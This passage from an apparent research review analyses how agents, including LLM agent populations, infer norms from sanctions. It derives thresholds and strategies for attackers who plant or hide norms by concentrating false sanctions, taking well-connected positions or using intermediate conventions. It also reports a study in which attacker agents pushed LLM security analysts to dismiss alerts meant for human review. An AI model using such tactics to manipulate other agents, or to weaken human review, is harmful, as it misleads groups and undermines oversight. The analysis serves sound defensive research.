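These findings are compatible because agents on Moltbook readily write disapproving things but rarely use the tools that would turn disapproval into a penalty, and their targets rarely react. An agent there would learn very little from sanctions on its own behaviour alone, but it would have more evidence if it read other agents' quarrels. None of these studies checked whether the disapproval matched what the community disapproved of, so they are evidence of how often agents sanction, not of how often those sanctions are false.

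It is also unclear whose sanctions these are. Moltbook agents follow configuration files written by their owners, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that an owner can use these files to make an agent manipulate or spam others. If the owner tells an agent that a competitor breaks the rules, the agent may denounce the competitor in good faith. The sanction is still false if the owner knew the accusation was untrue, so whether a sanction is false depends on what whoever decides on it believes. People may also be posting through their agents more directly. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six of the platform's viral themes to the agents that started them, and in four cases the timing of the posts, or a sharp decline after a forced restart, suggested human involvement.

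A platform with so few sanctions would be easy to attack. Anyone who cast a thousand downvotes during the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied would have roughly doubled the number on record. Some accounts are far more active than that, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) recorded 6,384 posts by a single author in 15 days. The platform's operator would have even more influence. Most agents fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and carry it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step on the list. If agents treat advice about downvoting the same way, whoever edits the checklist could have thousands of them sanction the same behaviour within the hour, and a learner that counted separate sanctioners would mistake this for a consensus.

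## How much random error can norm inference absorb?

A sanction log contains errors even when every member of the group is honest. Agents sometimes sanction harmless acts by mistake, and they let many real violations pass. The learner misses some sanctions. It can also misidentify the behaviour being sanctioned, for instance by recording that a pedestrian shouted at a cyclist for riding on the footpath when he was shouting about her missing lights. Some of these errors cancel out as the log grows, but others push the learner in the same direction every time, so a longer log makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

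### The 14.6% threshold

Take again the learner that expects agents to sanction X on 30% of opportunities if the norm exists and on 5% if it does not. If agents in fact sanction X on a fraction $f$ of $n$ opportunities, the odds of the norm change by a factor of

$$\left[\,6^{f}\times\left(\frac{0.70}{0.95}\right)^{1-f}\right]^{n}.$$

The evidence favours the norm when the expression in brackets is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

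$$f > \frac{\ln(0.95/0.70)}{\ln 6+\ln(0.95/0.70)}=\frac{0.305}{1.792+0.305}\approx 0.146.$$

With enough data, the learner will believe in the norm if agents sanction X on more than about 14.6% of opportunities, and reject it if they sanction X less often. The starting probability of 10% only affects how long this takes.

If the learner knows that harmless acts are sanctioned 5% of the time and violations 30% of the time, chance errors average out, because the first rate is well below the threshold for inferring a norm and the second is well above it. With 20 opportunities per act, four sanctions are enough to make a norm seem more likely than not, and a harmless act draws four or more about 1.6% of the time. A learner that considered 1,000 harmless acts would therefore adopt about 16 false norms, and it would miss about 11% of the real ones. With 100 opportunities per act, it would probably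 adopt no false norms and would miss fewer than one real norm in a thousand.

More data does not help if the learner has the rates wrong. Suppose agents mistakenly sanction X on 15% of opportunities while the learner assumes 5%. Since 15% is just above the threshold, evidence gradually builds up for a norm that does not exist. If exactly 15 of every 100 opportunities end in a sanction, each hundred multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 2.5, and after 1,000 opportunities the learner is 99.9% sure of it. In real logs the number of sanctions varies, and with a rate this close to the threshold, chance affects the learner's conclusion for a long time. After 1,000 opportunities, just over half of such learners would be more than 99% sure that the norm exists, and about three in ten would be more than 99% sure that it doesn't. After 10,000, about 88% would favour the false norm.

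The learner could protect itself by assuming that mistaken sanctions occur on 15% of opportunities. If it still expects sanctions on 30% of opportunities under the norm, each sanction only doubles the odds that the norm exists, and each opportunity without one multiplies them by about 0.82. The threshold then rises to about 21.9%. The table gives the probability that each learner assigns to the norm after 100 opportunities, starting from 10%.

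| Sanctions in 100 opportunities | Learner assumes 5% mistaken sanctions | Learner assumes 15% mistaken sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 15 | 22% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 99.99% | 2% |
| 25 | above 99.99% | 64% |
| 30 | above 99.99% | 99.3% |

A learner that assumes a higher error rate needs more data. If a group mistakenly sanctions X on 15% of opportunities and the learner assumes that rate, it needs about 39 opportunities on average to lower its belief in a false norm from 10% to 1%. If the true and assumed rates are both 5%, it needs about 12. The difference is larger when the norm is real. If agents sanction X on 30% of opportunities, a learner that assumes a 5% error rate reaches 99% certainty after about 21 opportunities, and one that assumes 15% after about 94. The learner that assumes 15% will also eventually reject any norm that the group enforces on only 20%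 of opportunities. A high assumed error rate therefore makes a learner less likely to accept false norms but more likely to miss weakly enforced ones.

### Missing sanctions and wrong descriptions

Unsanctioned violations don't mislead the learner as long as it expects them. In the example, it expects agents to sanction 30% of violations. If they sanction only 10%, the learner will become certain that there is no norm, even though agents sanction X twice as often as they would by mistake.

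The effect of missing a sanction depends on whether the learner also misses the violation. If it misses whole opportunities at random, it just has a shorter log. If it sees the violation but not the sanction, perhaps because a friend took the offender aside afterwards, it wrongly records approval. Missing half the sanctions in this way would reduce the apparent sanction rate from 30% to 15%, which is barely enough to support a real norm.

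The opposite bias arises when sanctions draw attention to acts the learner would otherwise have overlooked. Suppose agents sanction a harmless act on 5% of opportunities, and the learner notices every sanction but only a quarter of the opportunities that pass without a sanction. The apparent rate is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.25), or about 17%, and the learner will eventually infer a norm that does not exist, even though it is right about the group's error rate and everyone in the group is honest. The problem would be extreme for a learner that worked from a file of complaints, with no record of the occasions when nobody complained.

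Wrong descriptions of acts also average out only if they are random. If the learner occasionally confuses X with other acts, it records some sanctions for X under those acts and some of theirs under X. This brings the sanction rates closer together, so the learner needs more data to tell approved acts from disapproved ones. But if it always makes the same confusion, it learns the wrong norm. For example, if people object to cycling without lights, and most cyclists on the footpath at night lack them, a learner that cannot see lights will conclude that people object to cycling there.

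Timing can cause the same problem. Cranefield and colleagues assume that any sanction immediately follows the move that broke the norm. If sanctions regularly came one step late, and travellers tended to go to the same place next, the learner would conclude that this next place was prohibited. Obligations are harder still to infer, because the offence is an omission. If a waiter scowls at a customer who has just stood up without leaving a tip, a learner that looks for the event before the sanction may conclude that standing up is rude.

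### Errors in the Classifier Norm Model

Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier does not assume a fixed error rate. It judges each context against the group's average rate of zapping, which makes it much more tolerant of mistakes that affect every context equally. Let $r$ be the rate at which agents would zap in some context if they made no errors. Suppose they fail to zap on a fraction $m$ of the occasions when they should, and zap by mistake on a fraction $e$ of the others. The log then shows a rate of

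$$(1-m)\,r+e\,(1-r)=e+(1-m-e)\,r.$$

The average over all contexts changes by the same formula, so an above-average context stays above average as long as $m+e$ is less than 1. The classifier therefore needs more data to handle these errors but is not biased by them, whereas a Bayesian learner with fixed rates can draw wrong conclusions at an error rate of 15%.

This protection weakens as free-riding becomes rarer. Suppose agents zap free-riders on 30% of opportunities and accidentally zap cooperators on 2%. If half of all opportunities involve free-riders, the average zap rate is 16%, and a well-trained classifier gives cooperators a score of about 0.10. If free-riding falls to 1% of opportunities, the average zap rate drops to 2.3% and the cooperators' score rises to about 0.47. A short run of accidental zaps could then push that score above 0.5, and agents would start earning a bonus for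 punishing cooperators.

Something like this may have happened in one of Vinitsky and colleagues' ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. They trained three variants of the model in Clean Up, which runs faster than Allelopathic Harvest because it has fewer agents, and used ten random seeds for each. In the variant whose classifier never stopped learning, the group's total earnings rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell.

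Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish the cause but suggest two possibilities. Agents stop free-riding early in training, and if they are slower to stop zapping, random exploration will still lead them to zap agents that now cooperate. The classifier would then learn from these zaps to recommend punishing cooperation. Alternatively, the classifier may forget how to classify a behaviour that no longer occurs, so the behaviour comes back. Only the first explanation involves errors in the log, since the classifier could forget even if every zap were correct. Freezing the classifier prevents both problems, but it then keeps any mistakes it has already learned and cannot adapt if the norm changes.

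In another variant, each agent's classifier learned only from sanctions the agent had seen firsthand. These groups earned more than groups without classifiers but less than groups with a public log. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that each classifier had far fewer examples, which may have made the norm it learned noisier. The sample may also have been skewed, since an agent only sees what happens near the places it chooses to visit.

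The last variant reduced the penalty for zaps that the agent's classifier labeled as disapproved. This penalty and the bonus for an approved zap were both 0.9, less than the reward for eating an apple, so an agent could come out ahead by making a disapproved zap against a rival if this won it an apple. Earnings fell slightly but stayed above those of groups without the model. This suggests that the model can tolerate some self-interested zaps in its log, but Vinitsky and colleagues do not report how many more there were. They also plot average earnings without showing how much the ten runs varied, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. Since they never added mistaken zaps at a controlled rate, we cannot tell from these experiments what error rate the model would tolerate.

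### Experiments with rare sanctions and unruly agents

Where agents mostly comply, there may be too few sanctions to learn from. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* argues that learning from sanctions in such groups is difficult and perhaps impossible, and proposes learning from what agents avoid. But its basic method permanently removes a state from the list of possible prohibitions once any agent is seen entering it, so one violation in a thousand journeys is enough to erase a real norm. An extension allows for violations, although Cranefield and colleagues consider it too memory-intensive for domains of any reasonable size.

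*Norm identification in multi-agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) was the main earlier attempt to learn norms from sanctions. It used association rules, which pick out events that tend to occur together, such as dropping litter and receiving an angry look. The sanction-based method that did so badly in Cranefield and colleagues' comparison comes from this line of work. Even when agents disregarded the norms on only 1% of journeys, it recognised about 5% of the permitted routes after 20 journeys. Cranefield and colleagues say it inferred too many norms, but by their own counts it inferred about 8 in that case, and 16 when agents disregarded the norms on 30% of journeys. Both figures are below the 18 they usually allowed their Bayesian learner, so the problem may have been which norms it inferred.

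The Bayesian learner coped much better with agents that disregarded the norms. It recognised about 96% of permitted routes when agents did so on 1% of journeys, 81% when they did so on 60%, and 74% when they always did. The proportion of its "permitted" judgements that were correct fell from 65% to 57%. Agents that always disregard the norms reveal nothing about them through their choice of route, so the useful evidence in that case must have come from sanctions.

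These results show that the learner tolerates frequent violations, but not whether it tolerates unreliable sanctions. Cranefield and colleagues used the same optimistic sanctioning rates in every experiment, so the experiments don't show how well the learner would do if, for example, one sanction in five were a mistake.

Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, varied the error rate more systematically, although their learner watched behaviour and saw no sanctions in the main experiment. A simulated robot arm moved five blocks between three zones. The hidden norm required it to put a block in zone 2 if it had just put a red one in zone 1, except that square blocks could always go in zone 3. The robot ignored this norm on 0% to 55% of its runs, with three trials at each setting. The learner searched an unlimited set of possible norms by repeatedly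 making random changes to a candidate, tending to keep changes that helped it explain the behaviour better.

When the robot ignored the norm on up to 25% of runs, the learner generally gave the highest probability to the real norm or an equivalent one. At higher rates, it sometimes preferred the hypothesis that there was no norm. Even when the robot ignored the norm on 55% of runs, about 82% of the action sequences allowed by the learner's most frequent candidate also complied with the real norm.

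The failures above 25% probably reflect the number of runs observed and a starting belief that gave "no norm" a probability of one half, so 25% should not be read as a general limit. Cranefield and Dhiman assumed that the learner knew exactly how often the robot ignored the norm. If so, enough further runs should reveal the norm at any rate below 100%, because the robot would still comply slightly more often than chance. More runs would not guarantee this if the learner had the wrong error rate.

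More observations also helped in an experiment on cooperation, though its learner had a different task. Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026), in *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, simulated 100 agents that could give up a small payoff to give another agent a larger one. Some always helped, some never did, and some helped only agents with a good reputation. A central learner chose the norm that determined which acts earned a good reputation, and its reward was the level of cooperation. Before each choice, it saw a sample of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 interactions, but not the agents' strategies.

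Larger samples generally led to more cooperation, though not every increase in sample size raised it. With only one interaction to learn from, the learner chose the same norms for very different populations and could sustain cooperation from only a narrow range of starting points. With 1,000 interactions, it fitted the norm more closely to the population. But populations of mostly unconditional helpers and unconditional defectors did no better with the larger sample, probably because they drift towards defection whatever the norm. Pires and colleagues describe this as work in progress. Their learner selects norms rather than inferring them from sanctions, so the experiment supports the general point about sample size but gives no figure we could apply to a sanction log.

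All these calculations assume that the norm stays fixed while the learner collects data. Anagnou, Polani and Salge, in *The Effect of Noise on the Emergence of Continuous Norms*, found that errors can prevent a stable norm from forming. Their simulated agents ate from a shared supply and sanctioned anyone who took more than they considered acceptable. Without noise, sanctions surged at the start, then died down as the agents converged on a common portion. When Anagnou and colleagues added random variation to how much agents ate, how much they tolerated and how harshly they punished, most groups never converged and went on punishing each other indefinitely. Their populations stayed at around 20 agents, against thousands in the noise-free groups, although food was plentiful. The variation was large compared with the range of the traits, so smaller errors might do less damage. But a learner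 watching one of the noisy groups could not find the norm by averaging over a longer period, because what counted as acceptable would keep changing.

### Why tolerance of error does not imply tolerance of deception

Random errors are spread over many acts, while an attacker can direct all its false sanctions at one. Suppose a log covers 20 harmless acts with 100 opportunities each, and agents mistakenly sanction 5% of the time, which is also the error rate the learner assumes. There will be about 100 mistaken sanctions, or five per act on average. The learner needs to see 16 sanctions on one act before it considers a norm against that act more likely than not, and the chance that any of the 20 acts will receive that many is less than one in a thousand.

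Suppose the log contains the same number of unwarranted sanctions, but an attacker has issued enough of them to bring the total for one act to 20, while the other 80 are scattered over the remaining acts. The overall rate is still 5%, so a learner that checked its assumption against the whole log would find it correct. It would still be 99.99% sure that the group disapproves of the targeted act. If the attacker keeps sanctioning that act at the same rate, a longer log will make the learner more confident.

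The classifier's relative threshold does not solve the problem either. Mistakes spread over all acts raise the average along with the rate for each act, but sanctions concentrated on one act barely change the average. In this log, a well-trained classifier would give the targeted act a score of about 0.83. An attacker can do even better by targeting a rare act. After 20 opportunities, random mistakes will have produced about one sanction on such an act, and an attacker that adds four more will bring the Bayesian learner to 90%.

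## How few misleading agents can change the inferred norm?

An attacker can direct all its false sanctions at one act, but it still has to outweigh everyone else who could sanction that act and doesn't. We can use the way each learner reads the log to calculate what share of the sanctioning opportunities the attacker needs. We derived these thresholds rather than taking them from published results. They haven't been tested directly for either type of learner, because neither Vinitsky and colleagues nor Cranefield and colleagues included a misleading sanctioner in their experiments.

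### Creating a norm and hiding one

Take the Bayesian learner that expects sanctions on 30% of opportunities if a norm exists and on 5% if it doesn't, and so comes to believe in the norm once the rate passes about 14.6%. Suppose nobody minds X. Honest agents sanction it by mistake on 5% of their opportunities, and an attacker with a share $a$ of the opportunities sanctions it every time. The learner will eventually infer a norm if

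$$a+0.05\,(1-a)>0.146,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a>\frac{0.146-0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.10.$$

Now suppose the group does disapprove of X, and the attacker wants to hide this by never sanctioning it. Honest agents sanction X on 30% of their opportunities, so the learner will eventually reject the norm if

$$0.30\,(1-a)<0.146,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad a>1-\frac{0.146}{0.30}\approx 0.51.$$

The attacker therefore needs about 10% of the opportunities to create a false norm and about 51% to hide a real one. The difference arises because this group enforces its norms only some of the time. Honest agents sanction a harmless act 5% of the time, so an attacker that always sanctions it raises the rate on its own opportunities by 95 percentage points. Withholding sanctions for violations of a real norm lowers the rate by only 30 points, because honest agents sanction those violations just 30%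 of the time.

Stricter enforcement removes most of this difference. Throughout the table, honest agents sanction harmless acts on 5% of opportunities, and the learner knows how often the group enforces its real norms.

| Group sanctions real violations on | Learner assumes mistaken sanctions on | Share needed to create a norm | Share needed to hide one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of opportunities | 5% | 10% | 51% |
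| 60% | 5% | 22% | 57% |
| 90% | 5% | 41% | 51% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% | 27% |

The last row shows the more cautious learner from the previous section, which assumes more mistakes than the group makes. This assumption nearly doubles the share an attacker needs to create a norm, but nearly halves the share the attacker needs to hide one.

An attacker just above the threshold would need a long time to mislead the learner. If it had 12% of the opportunities, raising the learner's belief in the false norm from 10% to 99% would take about 176 opportunities on average. With 20%, it would take about 34. In a short log, an attacker with less than 10% may also succeed if honest agents happen to make a few mistakes about the same act.

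These are shares of the opportunities to sanction X, not of the group's members. In a group of 20, an attacker that spends its time where X happens might get three times as many opportunities as each other member. It would then have 3/22 of all the opportunities, or about 14%, which is enough to create a norm alone. To hide a norm alone, it would need about 20 times as many as each other member.

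### Counting sanctioners instead of sanctions

A learner can stop one busy agent from dominating the log by giving every sanctioner equal weight. It calculates how often each agent sanctions X when it has the chance, then averages these rates. The thresholds are still 10% and 51%, but they are now shares of agents. In a group of 20, one attacker can raise the average to at most 9.75%, however active it is. Two can raise it to 14.5%, just below the level at which the learner infers a norm, and three are enough to create one.

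Equal weighting makes the average noisier, because an agent that had one chance to sanction X counts as much as an agent that had a hundred. It also lets an attacker gain influence by posing as several agents, which a later section covers.

Taking the median of the sanctioners' rates protects much better against false norms. If every agent has had many opportunities, honest agents' rates cluster around 5% when there is no norm and around 30% when there is one. The median stays close to those values until attackers make up about half the group, whether they are trying to create a norm or hide one.

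The median protects less well when there is less data. If each agent has had five opportunities to sanction, a single mistaken sanction gives an honest agent a rate of 20%, which is above the threshold. About 23% of honest agents will have made at least one such mistake, so attackers need to make up only about 35% of the group to push the median above the threshold. They need about 40% to hide a real norm. With 20 opportunities per agent, these shares rise to 46% and 48%.

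The median also fails if only a few members enforce a norm. Suppose a third of the group sanctions X on 90% of opportunities and everyone else ignores it. The average is 30%, which is the rate the learner expects under a norm, but the median is zero. A learner using the median would miss this norm even if everyone were honest. The median is therefore a good choice only where most members do some of the sanctioning.

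### The above-average rule in the Classifier Norm Model

An attacker may need a much smaller share to mislead the Classifier Norm Model, because its training gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight. Vinitsky and colleagues do not work out what this implies for an attacker. The derivation below assumes an ideal classifier that has plenty of data and can reliably tell contexts apart.

Let $r_c$ be the fraction of opportunities in context $c$ that end in a zap, and $\bar r$ the fraction over the whole log. For the two kinds of event to have equal total weight, each zap must have a weight proportional to $1/\bar r$ and each non-zap a weight proportional to $1/(1-\bar r)$. In context $c$, the classifier's output $\Psi$ therefore minimises

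$$-\frac{r_c}{\bar r}\log\Psi-\frac{1-r_c}{1-\bar r}\log(1-\Psi).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Psi(c)=\frac{r_c/\bar r}{\,r_c/\bar r+(1-r_c)/(1-\bar r)\,}.$$

The output is exactly 0.5 when $r_c=\bar r$ and higher when $r_c$ is above average.

A context is above the overall average exactly when it is above the average of all the other contexts. So if honest agents zap X at a rate $h$, and agents zap at an average rate $r_o$ in the other contexts, an attacker that always zaps X needs a share

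$$a>\frac{r_o-h}{1-h}.$$

Suppose again that honest agents zap disapproved behaviour on 30% of opportunities and harmless behaviour on 5%. If a fifth of the other opportunities involve disapproved behaviour, $r_o$ is 10% and the attacker needs about 5.3% of the opportunities involving X. The Allelopathic Harvest game has 16 agents, so one attacker with an equal share would have 6.25%, which is enough. If only 2% of the other opportunities involve disapproved behaviour, $r_o$ falls to 5.5% and the attacker needs about 0.5%. The better a group behaves, the easier its classifiers are to mislead, because the attacker has a lower average zap rate to exceed.

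Hiding a norm by staying silent is harder than with the Bayesian learner. If X is the only disapproved behaviour, agents zap everything else on 5% of opportunities, and the attacker must hold about 83% of the opportunities involving X to bring its rate down to that level. But it can raise the average instead. If an attacker holds a share $a$ of all opportunities, spares X and zaps everything else, the rates become equal when

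$$0.30\,(1-a)=a+0.05\,(1-a),$$

which gives $a=0.20$. With a fifth of all opportunities, it could therefore hide the norm by punishing harmless behaviour indiscriminately. This would involve a great deal of zapping, and other agents could hardly fail to notice.

Both attacks are harder in Vinitsky and colleagues' games than these figures suggest. An attacker that fires whenever it can adds only one zap to the log each time its beam recharges, while a peaceful agent in the same place adds an approval at every step. An attacker's share of the log is therefore smaller than its share of the group.

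The attacker must also act before the classifier stops learning. Any false norm the classifier has learned by then will remain even if the attacker leaves, and honest agents may also have started to enforce it, which the next section covers.

The log records who zapped, so designers could give every sanctioner equal weight in this model too, by dividing the weight of each entry by the number of entries from the same agent. They could also train a separate classifier on each agent's zaps and take the median prediction, but each classifier would have far fewer examples to learn from.

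### Committed minorities and conventions

Experiments have directly tested a related question, which is how many committed agents it takes to overturn a group's convention. Committed agents keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. The agents in these experiments copy or coordinate with one another and do not infer norms from sanctions. Many lose points when they fail to match a partner, but the rules of the game impose that loss on both agents, so it does not express disapproval.

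This research goes back to models of human behaviour. In 1978, Mark Granovetter described how a behaviour can spread in a cascade if each person joins in once enough others have. In later theoretical models of conventions, a committed minority had to make up between 10% and 40% of the population to change the convention. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of 25% in an experiment with people.

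Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models*, continue this tradition with simple rule-following agents. Ordinary agents adopt whichever of two behaviours they have recently seen more often among their neighbours. Committed "influencers" never change their behaviour, and they move through the network by swapping places with neighbours. In many configurations, the influencers eventually converted everyone, and more movement made this happen faster.

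This probably would not happen to a learner that keeps a complete log. In Shymanski and colleagues' model, the group stays converted because once every ordinary agent has converted, nobody is left to demonstrate the old behaviour. But honest agents who leave X unpunished keep supplying evidence against a false norm, so if the attacker's share stays below 10%, the Bayesian learner becomes more certain of the truth over time. Mobility would still help the attacker if it led to more chances to sanction.

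*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) provides the first large set of results for language models. The researchers ran groups of 24 copies of the same model, or 48 in one case. In each game, two randomly drawn agents each chose one of two letters, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last few games, and its prompt did not mention a wider population. Once a group had settled on one letter, the researchers introduced committed agents that always chose the other.

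The share of committed agents needed to change the norm ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. The lowest share was one agent in a group of 48 running Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and the highest was 16 agents in a group of 24 running Llama-2-70b-Chat, which is a majority. Groups running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abandoned one of the letters without any committed agents. The 2% and 67% figures are not strictly comparable, because Ashery and colleagues used a different group size, memory length and time limit for Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

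Much of the variation came from a group's preference for one letter over the other, even though single agents with no history chose the two about equally. The preference arose because agents responded differently to equivalent histories depending on the letters involved. After one history of two failed games, a Llama 3.1 agent chose the letter M 85% of the time. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

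Language models that infer norms from sanctions may have similar hidden leanings, so one false norm could be much easier to plant than another. A designer who tested a model's resistance to one false norm would learn little about its resistance to others. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, because they depend on agents converting one another by copying. For the explicit Bayesian learner, a prior leaning towards a norm changes how long the attacker must wait, but not the share of misleading agents it needs.

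In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how much this threshold varies between pairs of conventions. They gave four open-weight models eight emotion words to choose from and used a mathematical approximation to predict the behaviour of large populations. In a DeepSeek population, a committed minority of 3% could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. Some changes happened without any committed agents, and others were impossible however many there were.

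An attacker that cannot replace one convention with another directly can sometimes move the group to an intermediate convention, wait for everyone to settle on it, and then promote the one it wants. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step required a smaller total commitment than the direct change. But some routes made an otherwise impossible change possible, or avoided the need for a committed majority. A few conventions were the intermediate step on many of the routes that required less commitment, so a defender could watch those conventions in particular.

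A third convention can help a minority of agents replace the old convention with their target, even if the group never settles on the third. In one simulated population based on a Qwen model, 14% of agents succeeded by promoting an intermediate word just long enough to unsettle the old convention, then switching to their real target. Promoting the target from the start would have taken 17%. If the 14% had switched too late, the group would have settled on the intermediate word.

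These indirect routes work because each new convention replaces the last. A learner that evaluates every candidate norm separately, as Oldenburg and Tan's does, wouldn't be more likely to accept one false norm because it had already accepted another. A neural classifier might be, if the two norms prohibited similar-looking acts. An attacker could then start by punishing behaviour that closely resembles a real offence and gradually move to more innocent acts, though Flint and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

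The attackers' position in the network matters as well as their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents on networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. The agents followed choice probabilities extracted earlier from four language models, and the conventions were pairs of words. On the most uneven network, where a few agents had many more links than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was about 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they held random positions and 35% when they held the worst-connected ones.

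These three figures correspond to almost the same share of interactions. According to Passaro and colleagues, the best-connected 2.5% of agents had about 55 links each, against an average of 8.6, so they filled about 16% of all the places in interactions. The worst-connected 35% had only four or five links each, so they also filled 16% to 18%. On a more even network, the median share of agents required was 15.4% in the worst-connected positions and 12.8% in random positions. Because the worst-connected agents had fewer links, their 15.4% filled only about 13% of the places in interactions, so these two medians also nearly match. Passaro and colleagues do not convert shares of agents into shares of interactions, and the results behind the medians vary widely between models and word pairs.

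This result should also hold for learners that weight all sanctions equally, because the thresholds derived above are also shares of sanctioning opportunities rather than of agents. Well-connected agents have more opportunities to sanction others, and if each learner sees only the sanctions near it, their sanctions also reach more learners.

It is less clear whether a network generally makes a group easier to mislead. In the Phi population, randomly placed committed agents had to make up a median of 29% of the group to overturn the stronger of two conventions when any two agents could interact. When each agent had four neighbours, the figure fell to 13%. In the Llama population, the same change raised it from 24% to 31%. These differences come from how agents copy their neighbours, and a learner that reads one public log has no such neighbours.

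### Forecasting an attack

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, tried to use records of a group's normal operation to forecast how it would respond to misleading agents. They had 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct act as security analysts, who had to either escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it. Pairs of agents judged the same alert and were rewarded for agreeing, and each agent remembered its last five partners' choices. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

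For the forecast, they first measured $g(d)$, the average probability that an honest agent dismissed the alert after seeing $d$ dismissals among its last five partners. They used only rounds without attackers. If honest agents dismiss at a rate $m$ and $k$ of the $N$ agents are attackers, a partner dismisses with probability of about

$$\phi=\frac{(N-k)\,m+k}{N}.$$

Treating the five remembered choices as independent, the forecast is the rate $m$ that reproduces itself:

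$$m=\sum_{d=0}^{5}\binom{5}{d}\,\phi^{d}(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d).$$

When agents dismiss more often, the others remember more dismissals, and $g$ converts these memories back into a dismissal rate. Without attackers, honest agents dismissed this alert a little over half the time. The forecasts for runs with attackers were close to what happened.

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast rate of dismissal | Measured rate |
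|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Magistrali and Shani had set a lenient tolerance of five percentage points. A guess of 65% every time would also have passed, although with an average error of 2.9 points instead of 0.6. In further tests with up to 48 agents, all the forecasts were within the tolerance, but those for groups under attack were about three points too high. All the population experiments used one model. Models from three other families gave nearly the same answer whatever their partners had done, so Magistrali and Shani could not test the method on them with these alerts.

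The attackers' influence grew gradually, with no tipping point at which the whole group switched. This may be because each agent was judging evidence as well as matching a partner, whereas the letters in Ashery and colleagues' game had no meaning. The alert was also deliberately borderline. When the instructions explicitly prohibited dismissing an alert with a missing record, six attackers that gave no reasons had almost no effect, and honest agents dismissed the alert 1.1% of the time. When the attackers added a persuasive reason, the rate rose to 4.9%, above the forecast of about 1%, which was based only on actions.

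The forecasting method should carry over to norm inference better than the numbers do. The Bayesian learner needs no experiment, because its formula gives the effect of any number of extra sanctions. For a language model, a designer could measure how its belief in a norm changes with the number of sanctions in its memory, then calculate what an attacker with a given share would achieve. But honest agents seldom sanction a harmless act many times, so an attack-free log contains few examples of what the attacker would do. Magistrali and Shani had a milder version of this problem, with only 185 decisions in which all five remembered partners had dismissed the alert. Observing a model alone was not a good substitute, since a forecast from single-agent tests put the group's normal dismissal rate 18 points too high.

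They also tested whether honest agents could protect one another by sharing their reasons. In six matched runs with six attackers, sharing reasons reduced the attack's effect on the dismissal rate from 14 points to 2.8, but it also made honest agents dismiss the alert more often when there was no attack. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when, for three rounds in a row, at least 75% of its honest agents had most recently chosen to dismiss the alert. Groups that shared reasons were captured after 16.5 rounds on average, slightly sooner than groups that did not (19.7). A defence can therefore reduce an attacker's influence and still leave the group closer to the outcome the attacker wants.

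### Recovery after the attackers leave

Honest agents recovered well after the attack. Magistrali and Shani exposed groups to six attackers for either five or 30 rounds, then replaced the attackers with new honest agents. They ran each duration eight times. After 30 more rounds, the average dismissal rate was 52.9% following the short attack and 53.1% following the long one, close to where each set of groups had begun. In a second scenario, the final difference between the two sets slightly exceeded the planned tolerance.

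They also tried three ways of dealing with attackers after capture, with four runs of each: replacing them, turning them into honest agents, or removing them without replacement. All 12 groups left the captured state within nine rounds. But all four groups whose attackers were removed without replacement became captured again about 50 rounds later. These groups had only six members left, and chance affects small groups more. Some groups that never had attackers also met the definition of capture for a while, so the relapses aren't clear evidence of lasting damage. Fluctuations in the agents' choices gave little warning of capture, and an alarm based on them went off before only one of 18 cases.

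The agents' short memories probably contributed a lot to the recovery. They took part in about two interactions per round, so new experience replaced everything in memory within about three rounds. A Bayesian learner with a complete log would recover far more slowly. If an attacker held 20% of 100 consecutive opportunities, the learner would need about 99 honest opportunities to return to its original belief. After an attack ten times as long, it would need about 990. A learner that used only the latest 100 opportunities would never need more than 100 to recover, but it would be more likely to mistake a run of honest errors for a norm and would forget norms that agents rarely have a chance to enforce.

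## Can false enforcement make a norm real?

The recovery times in the previous section assume that honest agents keep ignoring X after the attacker leaves. But if they have come to believe in the false norm, they may start enforcing it themselves, and the log will keep accumulating evidence for it.

The argument that a false norm can become real assumes that a norm consists at least partly in what the group sanctions, and that learners sanction what they infer the group sanctions. If both are true, a false sanction can lead learners to create the pattern of sanctions that it falsely implied already existed.

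Theorists disagree about how central punishment is to a norm. *Human and nonhuman norms* reports that some define social norms partly by third-party punishment, which is punishment by people the offence did not affect. It also reports that researchers dispute how much people punish in this way outside economic games. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that sanctions are part of what makes something a group's norm.

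The second premise holds by design in the Classifier Norm Model, whose agents earn a bonus for zapping whatever they predict the group would zap. It fails for a learner that only complies, such as Cranefield and colleagues' traveller, which uses its beliefs to choose a route. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that human societies differ substantially in their rules about when to punish. This suggests that people learn these rules from those around them, though how they do so remains unclear.

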